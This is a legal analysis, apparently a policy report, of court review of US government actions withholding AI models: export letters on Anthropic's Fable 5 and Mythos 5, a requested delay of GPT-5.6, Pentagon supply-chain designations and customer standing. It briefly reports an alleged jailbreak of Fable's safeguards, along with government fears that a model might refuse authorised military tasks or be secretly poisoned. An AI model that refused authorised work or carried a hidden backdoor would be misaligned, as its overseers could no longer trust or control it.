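The House vote is some evidence that the government did not already have this power, though legislators sometimes only want to remove a doubt. Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, said only that existing laws "do not explicitly cover" remote access. Courts also tend to give little weight to what one chamber thinks about a law that an earlier Congress passed. The members were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting chips in foreign data centres, but the legal question is nearly the same for a model. If a company in Shanghai can rent an American chip over the internet without anyone exporting it, it is hard to see why sending a question to Fable would count as an export.

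The House vote alone would not defeat the letter, but it is consistent with the bureau's long-standing practice, which is better evidence. An earlier version of the bill passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. On June 25, 2026, almost two weeks after Lutnick had acted as if he already had the power, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) still urged Congress to close the "loophole". Even if the bill passed, BIS would have to write regulations specifying which items and users it covered.

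### How far do the lawyers disagree?

Legal commentators disagree less than their headlines suggest. Rozenshtein, the most favourable of them, found the legal framework "facially plausible", but he wrote on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. He did not yet know that Lutnick had relied on a rule about military intelligence, and he already thought it "far from clear" that remote use is an export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has fairly regularly sent is-informed letters to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but it calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. Harvard Law Review, which had the letter's text, concludes that the legal backing is "novel and uncertain".

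Other critics object to using export law for this purpose at all. Phillips-Robins wrote that export law is "not a roving license to ban unsafe products". The R Street Institute argues that the letter amounted to the mandatory preclearance that Trump's June order had ruled out. R Street's point is a fair political criticism but a weak legal one, because the order left the department's other powers intact.

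None of these writers argues that every question from a foreign user is an export. The order's legal basis was probably strongest for restricting access to the weights, which mattered least to the public, and weakest for taking a product away from millions of people.

### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which underlies many US sanctions, avoids some of these problems because it covers transactions and property as well as exports. The Treasury's Russia sanctions already restrict some "cloud-based services". If the government can bar an American company from providing cloud services to a Russian firm, it might seem able to forbid access to Fable.

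The president would first need a declared national emergency that covers the situation. Harvard Law Review considers the one declared in an earlier order, Executive Order 13873, over foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American communications technology. But that order was designed for imports, and under it agencies determine which countries or persons are adversaries, so it would be a strange basis for cutting off Canada. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

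A further obstacle is the Berman Amendment, an exception in the emergency-powers law that stops the president from restricting trade in "informational materials", such as books and films. A model's answers are arguably informational too, as Legion contends in its lawsuit. According to the Harvard Law Review, the export regulations lack this exception. But the emerging-technology statute that Lutnick cited has a version of it, which bars the Secretary from using that statute to control technology "described in section 1702(b)", the subsection that contains the Berman Amendment. The government could therefore face the same objection under that statute. It is uncertain how much this would help a challenger, since the amendment does not cover some materials that other export laws control.

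### Is a model speech?

If a model or its output is speech, a statute alone doesn't give the government the power to hold it back, because the restriction must also satisfy the First Amendment. The closest precedent began in the early 1990s, when the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle online. The rules required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence first, according to the news outlet SAN (2026). He sued, and a federal judge ruled that code is speech.

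In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to one another, but left open whether object code deserves the same protection. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. Regulators loosened the rules before the rehearing, and the case ended a few years later without a final appellate ruling. Lawyers can use the panel's reasoning, but no court has to follow it. The export regulations still don't cover encryption source code in a printed book, though they can cover the same code on a disk.

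Weights are harder to defend as speech than Snuffle because nobody reads them to learn an idea, and Rozenshtein has argued elsewhere that distributing them does not automatically deserve First Amendment protection. The model's answers have a stronger claim, because people do read them and American courts recognise a right to receive information as well as to speak. The government would reply that it was restricting what Fable can do, such as finding holes in software, and not its opinions. That reply is strong for a working attack script, but Lutnick's order also covered output such as contract summaries, for which it is weak.

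### What a licensing scheme for speech requires

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reviewed a state law that required cinemas to submit films to a censorship board before showing them. This was a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. The Court held that a board that wanted to ban a film had to go to court itself and prove that the film was not protected speech. Any ban before the ruling had to be brief, and the ruling had to come promptly.

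Lutnick's letter would fail this test on almost every point. The controls applied "until further notice". Anthropic had to apply for permission, and under the regulation Lutnick cited, BIS reviews such applications with a presumption of denial. The government never had to go before a judge or prove anything.

The test may not apply, however. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court decided that a city could require permits for large gatherings in its parks without these safeguards, because the permits did not depend on what people planned to say. Judges could treat the controls on Fable the same way if they saw them as a rule about a dangerous tool. A challenger would need to persuade them that the government was licensing what people may read.

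The question is different for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, because officials need no special statute to ask a company to wait. If the model's output is speech, the relevant precedent is probably *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The distributors were formally free to ignore the lists, but the Supreme Court treated the system as an unlawful prior restraint because the threat made them comply. OpenAI has not claimed that anyone threatened it, but a lawyer arguing that someone did would quote Kessler's testimony about the tools his bureau could use.

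## Can a US court review a decision to withhold a model?

A federal judge can in principle hear a claim that officials breached the Constitution by withholding a model, whatever mechanism they used. The more common kind of review, in which the judge also considers whether the decision was reasonable, is much harder to get. Congress exempted export controls from this kind of review, and it mostly doesn't cover informal requests or the President's own acts.

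### The ordinary route

Most challenges to federal agencies rest on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. The act lets a person harmed by an agency's action ask a court to set that action aside because it was arbitrary, exceeded the agency's powers or skipped a required procedure. The challenger generally has to wait for final agency action, which is a completed decision with legal consequences.

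Under the Supreme Court's test in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an agency's action is final if the agency has finished deciding and the action settles somebody's rights or obligations or has other legal consequences. In that case, a wildlife agency had advised that an irrigation project threatened two species of fish. The Court treated the advice as final because it changed what the agency running the project could lawfully do. A bad score from CAISI changes nobody's legal position, so a developer probably could not sue over the score alone. Lutnick's letter of June 12 would easily have passed the test, since it imposed a licence requirement and threatened criminal penalties.

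An agency can take final action without a formal document. In February 2026 Hegseth wrote on X that no company doing business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later argued that he could not have meant this literally, because he had no such power. Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She reasoned that Hegseth, as head of the department, had announced a definite position with immediate effect. She also reasoned that if a lack of authority made an action less than final, courts could never strike down the actions that most need it.

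Once an action is final, a judge can review the reasoning behind it under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Reagan administration had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, without properly considering whether to require airbags alone. The Supreme Court held that an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts its evidence or is implausible. The challenger has to show that the agency made one of these mistakes.

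Lutnick would have struggled to meet even this fairly lenient test. He gave no reasons in his letter, and he included Mythos 5 although the alleged jailbreak concerned Fable's safeguards. Nothing public shows that he considered a narrower order.

### Export orders

However, no court could have reviewed the letter under that test. In 50 U.S.C. 4821, Congress exempted functions exercised under the Export Control Reform Act from the APA's main procedural rules and from its whole chapter on judicial review. A judge therefore cannot set aside an export order merely because it was arbitrary.

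Courts have accepted exemptions like the one in the Act while still hearing a narrower set of claims. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld a similar exemption in an earlier export statute, partly because judges could still hear constitutional claims and claims that the Secretary had acted outside his powers. A challenger could argue that if remote access is not an export, Lutnick was not exercising a function under the Act, so the exemption does not apply. But that argument would give every challenger full review just for alleging that the department had exceeded its powers, which would leave little of the exemption.

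Lawyers call the latter ultra vires claims, and they rarely succeed. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a yarn maker in Xinjiang challenged the Commerce Department's decision to restrict its access to American goods over alleged forced labour. Because the APA did not apply, the company had to show that the department had plainly violated a specific statutory prohibition that was "clear and mandatory". The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, found that it was unlikely to do so. The Supreme Court applied a similarly strict standard in *NRC v. Texas* (2025).

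Lawyers have mainly debated whether a chat with Fable is an export, but under this standard that objection to the Anthropic letter may not be enough, because an official who stretches a definition has not necessarily defied a clear prohibition. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts have interpreted statutes without deferring to agencies, but that decision rested on the APA. Anthropic would have a better argument that agencies had not first identified its models as emerging technology, which Congress required them to do. Even if a judge agreed, the government could still rely on the military-intelligence regulation.

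Constitutional claims face no such special hurdle. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged President Obama's order to sell its wind farms near a Navy site. The statute barred review of the President's action, but the D.C. Circuit still heard the company's due process claim. Courts normally decide APA claims on the administrative record alone, but Judge Lin noted that courts in her circuit typically allow discovery on constitutional claims that differ meaningfully from the APA claims. Anthropic could have sought internal messages about the Amazon finding through such discovery.

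A company can also appeal within the Commerce Department. Under 15 C.F.R. part 756, anyone directly and adversely affected can appeal most administrative actions of the Bureau of Industry and Security to the under secretary within 45 days. The action stays in force during the appeal unless he suspends it, and he need only decide within a reasonable time. Anthropic would have had to ask the under secretary, Kessler, to overrule his boss, who had signed the letter. The appeal might have persuaded officials to correct a technical mistake, but it would not have put the decision before an independent judge.

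### The President and his advisers

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets courts review final actions by agencies, and the Supreme Court decided in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an agency. Massachusetts had lost a seat in the House of Representatives after the Commerce Department changed how the census counted federal employees overseas. The President could change the figures that the Commerce Secretary reported, so the Secretary's report was not a final action. The Court still considered the constitutional claims.

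*Dalton v. Specter* (1994) prevents challengers from getting around this by presenting every legal complaint as a constitutional one. Senator Arlen Specter and others sued to stop the closure of a naval shipyard in Philadelphia. The Court held that a President who exceeds his authority under a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution, and that judges cannot review his choice if the statute leaves it to his discretion.

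Courts have similarly held that the APA does not cover advisers whose only job is to assist the President. It is less clear how they would treat the National Cyber Director, whose office Congress created by statute. If a White House adviser asks a developer to delay a model, a challenger may therefore have no agency to sue and no final action for a court to review.

Plaintiffs usually sue the officials who carry out the President's order rather than the President. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, the companies sued his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, and won. In 2026, Judge Lin likewise stopped agencies from carrying out President Trump's instruction to abandon Anthropic's products, while leaving him out of the case. She relied on the First Amendment and due process. She rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his powers, because Anthropic had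 only mentioned some procurement statutes in passing and, under *Dalton*, violating them would not have been enough to support the claim anyway.

The same approach could work against acts under Executive Order 14409. If the NSA labeled a model a covered frontier model and this led only to a voluntary test, a court would probably find that the label had no legal consequences. If another agency later used that label to refuse a contract, the developer would have something to challenge.

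### When officials only ask

The government's request to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 probably fails both parts of the *Bennett* test. Officials left OpenAI legally free to refuse, and they may never have written down a decision. OpenAI's best claim would be under the *Bantam Books* doctrine, which forbids officials from using threats to suppress speech.

The Supreme Court applied that doctrine again in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). After a school shooting, Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, pressed insurers to cut ties with the National Rifle Association. According to the NRA, she told executives at Lloyd's that she would go easy on unrelated breaches of insurance law if they stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that these allegations, if true, described unlawful coercion. They considered the official's wording and tone, her power over the listener,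 whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether she referred to adverse consequences.

For GPT-5.6, the evidence is strongest on power. OpenAI received its request within two weeks of the Anthropic letter, which Sacks says followed a refusal. The evidence on the other points is weaker, because nobody has published the officials' words and OpenAI described the arrangement in cooperative terms. Kessler's remark about the bureau's tools came in July, so it can help show how officials thought but not what they told OpenAI in June.

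Government lawyers might also argue that they were regulating a product launch, not speech. Judge Lin read *Vullo* as rejecting a similar defence, that an official who targets business relationships is regulating only conduct. That reading would help OpenAI only if the officials meant to suppress speech, or if the model's output counts as speech. The larger practical problem is that the developer, which has the best evidence of a threat, would have to accuse officials whose goodwill it needs for its next release.

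### Eighteen days

Federal courts decide only live disputes. When Lutnick ended the licence requirement on June 30, there was no longer an order for a judge to block, so a case challenging the requirement could become moot, meaning that a ruling would make no practical difference. A claim for damages would prevent that, but the APA does not provide for damages, and the federal government is generally immune from claims for sales lost because of an unlawful order.

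Under the voluntary-cessation exception, officials cannot always end a case by stopping the challenged conduct. The Supreme Court applied this exception in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, said that FBI agents had told him in Sudan that he was on the No Fly List and could get off it by becoming an informant. He sued, and the government later removed him and declared that it would not put him back "based on the currently available information". The Court unanimously let his case continue. The government had to show that it could not reasonably be expected to repeat its conduct, and a promise tied to current information did not show that.

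The exception fits the Anthropic controls fairly well, because Lutnick never conceded that his letter was unlawful and Kessler defended the authority it relied on. The government would answer that it acted on new facts, mainly a better classifier, and that any future order would concern a different model and different evidence. A challenger would do better to contest whether the department may treat remote access as an export at all, since that question would arise again in the same form.

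Courts also make an exception for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The challenger must show that the action was too short to be fully litigated and that the challenger can reasonably expect to face the same action again. Eighteen days is clearly too short, since the Supreme Court held in 2016 that even two years could be too short. The expectation of repetition is harder to prove, particularly for a customer such as Legion, which sued a week before the controls ended.

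A judge can issue a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues, before the damage is done. In the Pentagon dispute, Judge Lin issued one 17 days after Anthropic sued. At that speed, she would have ruled on the export controls one day before they ended if Anthropic had sued the day the letter arrived. Anthropic did not challenge the controls in court. HSF Kramer notes that it chose to negotiate, and suggests that other companies may also get faster results that way than by suing. Negotiating was probably sensible for the company, but it left the legal questions unanswered for the next developer.

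### Two designations, two courts

Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply chain risk. The case is the best example of judges examining government action against an AI developer, although the designation restricted military use of Claude, the company's family of models, and did not stop a release.

The dispute began over a contract, when the Pentagon demanded in autumn 2025 the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24 Hegseth gave it three days to agree, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.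 The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced his ban on contractors.

Hegseth followed this with formal designations under two statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and includes the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product. Congress requires challenges under the 2018 Act to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, while those under the older statute start in an ordinary trial court. On March 9 Anthropic filed in both courts, claiming that the government had punished it for its speech, denied it a fair process, misread the statutes and acted arbitrarily.

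### The California ruling

On August 27, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. To prove retaliation, the company had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still defeat the claim by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

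Officials supplied much of the evidence of motive themselves. Hegseth's post accused the company of "a master class in arrogance". The Pentagon's only analysis was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who blamed the increased risk partly on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that the company's contract position alone would have led to the designation. Judge Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic had kept similar restrictions for two years while the Pentagon praised its work and gave it a high security clearance. Michael also emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal.

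She found that the government had violated due process by acting without first giving the company a chance to answer. An emergency could have excused this, but the government had not shown one. An answer might have mattered. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Government lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version.

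Judge Lin found several faults under the APA. Section 3252 covers covert sabotage, but Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms. Hegseth claimed that no less intrusive measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. Pentagon regulations also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. She concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

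The judge decided to set the designation aside and grant a permanent injunction, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Anthropic lost its claims against several agencies, including the Commerce Department, under another section of the APA because the record did not show that the agencies had taken more than interim steps.

### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government. On April 8 it refused to suspend the other designation during the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals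 Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On September 25 the court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Rao that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised. They had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, but the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to a report carried by Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

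The majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, and the split is partly explained by the difference between the statutes. Someone can "manipulate" a product without being an adversary or a saboteur. But the D.C. Circuit also rejected the constitutional claims on much the same facts, which the statutory difference does not explain.

The courts disagree about whether it mattered that Anthropic had no chance to respond. Judge Lin would not assume that it made no difference. She quoted an August decision in which the D.C. Circuit had declined to make that assumption for Hesai, a company that the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. Five weeks after the Hesai decision, the D.C. Circuit majority in Anthropic's case called the procedural failings harmless because an earlier process "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. The quoted wording comes from Anthropic's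 petition for a rehearing, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. This standard is worrying because an official can meet it by refusing to reconsider.

Anthropic filed the petition on October 13, asking the panel or the full court to reconsider. The government opposed it on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On November 20, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision by that date. The designation under the 2018 Act remains in force, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors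 to keep complying with it despite the California injunction.

### Would the same claims free a withheld model?

If Anthropic had challenged the export letter before Judge Lin, she could not have used the APA parts of her ruling. Anthropic would have needed the constitutional claims, and the facts were less helpful. Lutnick's letter contained no insults. Rozenshtein reports that Hegseth celebrated the controls, writing that they showed why the Pentagon had been right to have "kicked" Anthropic out. But Judge Lin distinguished her case from a Ninth Circuit case in which a few hostile remarks accompanied an order with a genuine security basis, and the government would compare the export letter to that order. The government would also point out that officials slowed OpenAI's model two weeks later, which makes it harder to argue that they singled out Anthropic.

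The outcome of a due process claim would be harder to predict. Anthropic had about a day of talks before the letter, but says it received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The government could also plausibly claim an emergency, because it believed a dangerous tool was already on public sale. A judge would have to decide how much proof of that emergency to demand, and the evidence might be classified.

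The main routes to court compare as follows. The last row describes a system that Congress would have to create.

| Gate or action | Route to court | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Informal request, as for GPT-5.6 | First Amendment claim of coercion | No final agency action, and the developer must prove a threat |
| Export order, as for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Constitutional or ultra vires claim; internal appeal to the under secretary | Exemption from the APA, and the order may end before a ruling |
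| President's own order | Suit against the agencies that carry it out | The President is not an agency, and *Dalton* limits claims that he exceeded a statute |
| Supply-chain designation (not a gate) | Trial court under section 3252; D.C. Circuit under section 4713 | Deference on national security, and the broader definition in section 4713 |
| Statutory licence | APA, or an appeal that the statute provides | Deference on technical predictions, and the model stays off the market meanwhile |

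## Who has standing to challenge the decision?

Anthropic never sued over the export controls of June 2026, but one of its customers, a California legal-technology company called Legion, did. Legion had received no order. Before a judge could decide whether the controls were lawful, Legion would have had to show standing, a personal stake in the dispute. This is often the hardest part of a case for people other than the developer.

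### Injury, cause and remedy

The Constitution limits federal judges to deciding "cases" and "controversies". In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court took this to mean that a plaintiff must show an injury, a link between the injury and the defendant's conduct, and a good chance that winning would remedy the injury. The injury must be concrete and personal to the plaintiff, and it must have happened already or be imminent.

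Conservation groups had brought the case against a rule that excused federal agencies from consulting wildlife officials about projects they funded abroad. One member had visited the habitat of the Nile crocodile in Egypt, another had visited that of elephants and leopards in Sri Lanka, and both hoped to return. The Court held that hoping to return some day, without definite plans, was not an imminent injury. It added that standing is usually easy to show for a person the government regulates, but "substantially more difficult" for someone hurt by how the government regulates somebody else. When officials withhold a model, nearly everyone except the developer is in the second group.

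Plaintiffs who sue under the APA must also meet the zone-of-interests test. Their interest has to be at least arguably one that the relevant statute protects or regulates. The test is lenient, but in 1991 the Supreme Court held that postal workers' unions failed it when they objected to private couriers carrying some international mail. The Court reasoned that Congress had created the postal monopoly to protect the mail service, not its employees' jobs.

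An American company hurt by an export order would probably pass the zone-of-interests test, because Congress told officials in the Export Control Reform Act to consider the effect on the US economy before they impose controls. However, the Act exempts export orders from APA review, and it is less clear whether the test applies to the claims that remain.

### The developer

Anthropic would have had little trouble establishing standing. Lutnick addressed the letter to its chief executive, the company lost sales, and a ruling against the letter would have let it switch the models back on.

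A developer can have standing even when officials direct their orders to others. In the Pentagon dispute, the instructions to federal agencies and defence contractors hurt Anthropic because its customers had to obey them. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the merits, which she could do only if Anthropic had standing.

OpenAI would have a harder time establishing standing over GPT-5.6. It could easily show that thirteen days of limited release cost it money, but officials had only requested the limits, so the government would argue that OpenAI had injured itself by agreeing. To prove that the government caused the loss, OpenAI would need evidence that officials had threatened it, which is much the same evidence it would need to win the case.

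### Legion's complaint

Legion LegalTech Corp., a San Jose company, sells software that drafts pleadings, discovery requests and motions. It builds the software on frontier models, including Anthropic's, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On June 23, 2026, it filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* (No. 1:26-cv-02225) in the federal trial court in Washington. The defendants included Lutnick, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*.

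In its complaint, Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, which it called integral to building and running its platform. It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and violated the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick had not cited the emergency-powers law, so Legion was presumably answering an argument the government might make later.

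Legion also argued that no existing export classification covers cloud access to a model, and that all frontier models can review code for vulnerabilities, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It quoted an independent reviewer who considered the government's response "way out of line". The reviewer was probably Katie Moussouris, who had read the Amazon report.

The company wanted the judge to vacate the order and to stop officials from enforcing it during the case. Reports differ on whether it requested a preliminary injunction when it filed or only announced that it would.

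Legion called its harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that it could never regain the ground it lost during a suspension, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The claim of existential harm is hard to credit because Fable had been on sale for three days when it was suspended, and Anthropic's other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). But that weakness would have mattered more for the injunction, which requires irreparable harm, than for standing, which requires only a real injury.

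Legion may have had standing even without its contract. In 1990 the D.C. Circuit let consumer groups challenge fuel-economy standards because the standards made it harder for their members to buy large cars. A company that can no longer buy the model it wants has a similar complaint.

Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, gave a broader reason for suing. He asked what would stop officials from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. The worry is sensible, but anyone who uses AI could share it, so it would not have given Legion standing.

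### Who switched the model off?

The government's best objection to standing was that Anthropic, not the government, had cut off Legion's access to the model. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* describes Anthropic as having taken the model down voluntarily "in a manner of speaking". Legion anticipated this objection in its complaint, writing that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had merely complied under threat.

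Legion's answer is convincing in the case of the Canadian developers, because Anthropic had no licence to supply them. The letter did not cover American engineers in San Jose, who lost access only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality.

Still, a plaintiff can trace an injury to the government through a third party's decision. In *Bennett v. Spear*, which also set the test for final agency action, ranchers and irrigation districts sued the wildlife agency over its advice to the agency that controlled their water. The Supreme Court held that they had standing because the advice had a "determinative or coercive effect" on the second agency. A letter backed by criminal penalties is at least as coercive. Lutnick reportedly replied to Amodei that taking the model down was "the point", which would also have helped Legion if it could have proved the exchange in court.

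Legion's argument that using a model in the cloud is not an export created a problem for its own case, however. If the argument is correct, the letter, which restricted only exports and transfers, may never have required Anthropic to cut Legion off, and Anthropic may have done so out of excessive caution. Government lawyers could then have blamed Anthropic for the loss. But they would have had to tell the judge that the letter did not restrict ordinary access, which would have given Legion most of what it wanted.

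Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government for cutting off* and News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) report that Anthropic had already restored Fable 5, with nationality checks, before Legion sued. If true, this would complicate the question of causation, but neither article gives a source. Anthropic says it restored Fable 5 only on July 1, and The Next Web reported on June 24 that both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still offline. The first partial return was of Mythos 5, which Anthropic announced on June 27, according to MeriTalk.

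The claim that access was restored earlier is therefore almost certainly wrong. Courts assess standing as of the day the plaintiff files, and on June 23 nobody at Legion could use Fable. If the checks had existed, Legion's American engineers would have regained access to the model. The government could also have argued that Anthropic had been able to sort its users all along.

Legion dropped the suit once access returned, and no court ever ruled on whether it had standing. A judge might well have found the case moot by then. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that the suit "was never just about Legion", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. She saw it as a test of whether an agency can shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process.

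### Other customers

Legion's nationality mattered more to its standing than the press coverage suggests. Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic’s Top-Line AI Restored* (2026) calls it a Canadian company, but the other reports describe it as American. A company incorporated in Canada would itself have been a foreign person under the letter, according to the definition quoted by Harvard Law Review, so it could have traced its whole loss directly to the order.

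However, a firm in Toronto would have had fewer claims to bring than Legion. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens and organisations outside US territory have no rights under the US Constitution. Because APA review was also closed, the firm would have had to rely mainly on an ultra vires claim. Legion could at least have argued that the order violated its own First Amendment right to receive information.

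Customers who had to wait for GPT-5.6 would have had to show that the government caused the delay and that a court could remedy it. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social-media users claimed that federal officials had pressed platforms such as Facebook to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing, largely because the platforms had their own reasons for moderating posts and had often started before officials complained. OpenAI's customers would have had better evidence, since the company publicly connected its limited release with a government request. But developers often stagger releases for their own reasons, and a judge could not have ordered OpenAI to sell its model sooner because the company would not have been a defendant.

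### Competitors and the wider market

An AI company usually gains when officials withhold a rival's model, so it has no injury to sue over. It has a better argument for standing if officials clear the rival's model, because the D.C. Circuit often recognises an injury when an agency exposes a company or person to more competition. In *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2010), for example, the court allowed scientists working with adult stem cells to challenge federal guidelines that let embryonic stem-cell researchers compete for the same grants.

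Officials can also cause competitive injuries by withholding a model from some users and not others. Suppose Lutnick's June 26 list of organisations that could use Mythos 5 left out a cybersecurity company but included two of its competitors. The company would have to bid against them for the same clients without the best tool for finding flaws. The Supreme Court has held, in a case about city construction contracts, that losing the chance to compete on equal terms is an injury even if the plaintiff might have lost the contract anyway. A judge might hesitate to extend that reasoning to private clients, but the company would clearly have more than a general grievance.

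Some companies have no contract with the developer but still depend on its products. For example, a consultancy that helps banks install Fable loses work when Fable becomes unavailable. *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025) should help such companies. Fuel producers had challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's approval of California rules that made carmakers sell more electric cars. The rules did not regulate the fuel producers, and the D.C. Circuit had dismissed their case because they had not shown carmakers would behave differently without the rules.

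The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two. It reasoned that rules designed to reduce petrol use would predictably reduce petrol sales, and that removing them would probably increase sales at least a little. The fuel producers did not need sworn statements from carmakers, who might not want to antagonise their regulator. Anthropic's customers were in a similar position in June. Anthropic was negotiating with the government, had publicly thanked the administration for working with it, and had little reason to help someone else's lawsuit. Under *Diamond*, a judge could infer from the circumstances that Anthropic would bring its models back if a court set the order aside.

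### People who fear a released model

Suppose officials clear a model and the manager of a rural hospital believes criminals will use it to attack her systems. Even if a court could review the clearance, she would still have to establish standing under *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013).

Lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups challenged a law that allowed the government to intercept foreigners' communications, fearing that the government would record their calls with clients and sources abroad. The Supreme Court ruled against them because the harm was not "certainly impending". Before any harm occurred, officials would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, use this law rather than another, get a secret court's approval, intercept the contacts' communications, and capture a plaintiff's own communications among them. The plaintiffs had also spent money to avoid surveillance,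 for instance by flying abroad to meet people, but the Court said that they could not create standing by spending money because of a speculative fear.

The harm the hospital manager fears depends on a similar chain of events. A criminal has to choose this model over its rivals, get past its safeguards, find a flaw the hospital has not repaired, and attack that particular hospital. Each step depends on decisions by people nobody can identify yet.

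The Court has sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead, and the D.C. Circuit has tried to say how large the risk must be. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Its expert estimated that the exemptions would cause more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 non-fatal cases of skin cancer.

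A panel of judges first dismissed the pesticide case after calculating that one person's annual risk of death was 1 in 4.2 billion. On rehearing, they withdrew that opinion and considered the lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer instead, which was 1 in 129,000 by the agency's figures and 1 in 200,000 by those of an industry group that had joined the case. They decided that either figure was enough for standing, since two to four of the suing group's nearly half a million members would be expected to develop cancer. The pesticide and the expert's estimates were the same in both opinions, but the judges measured the risk of a different illness over a longer period.

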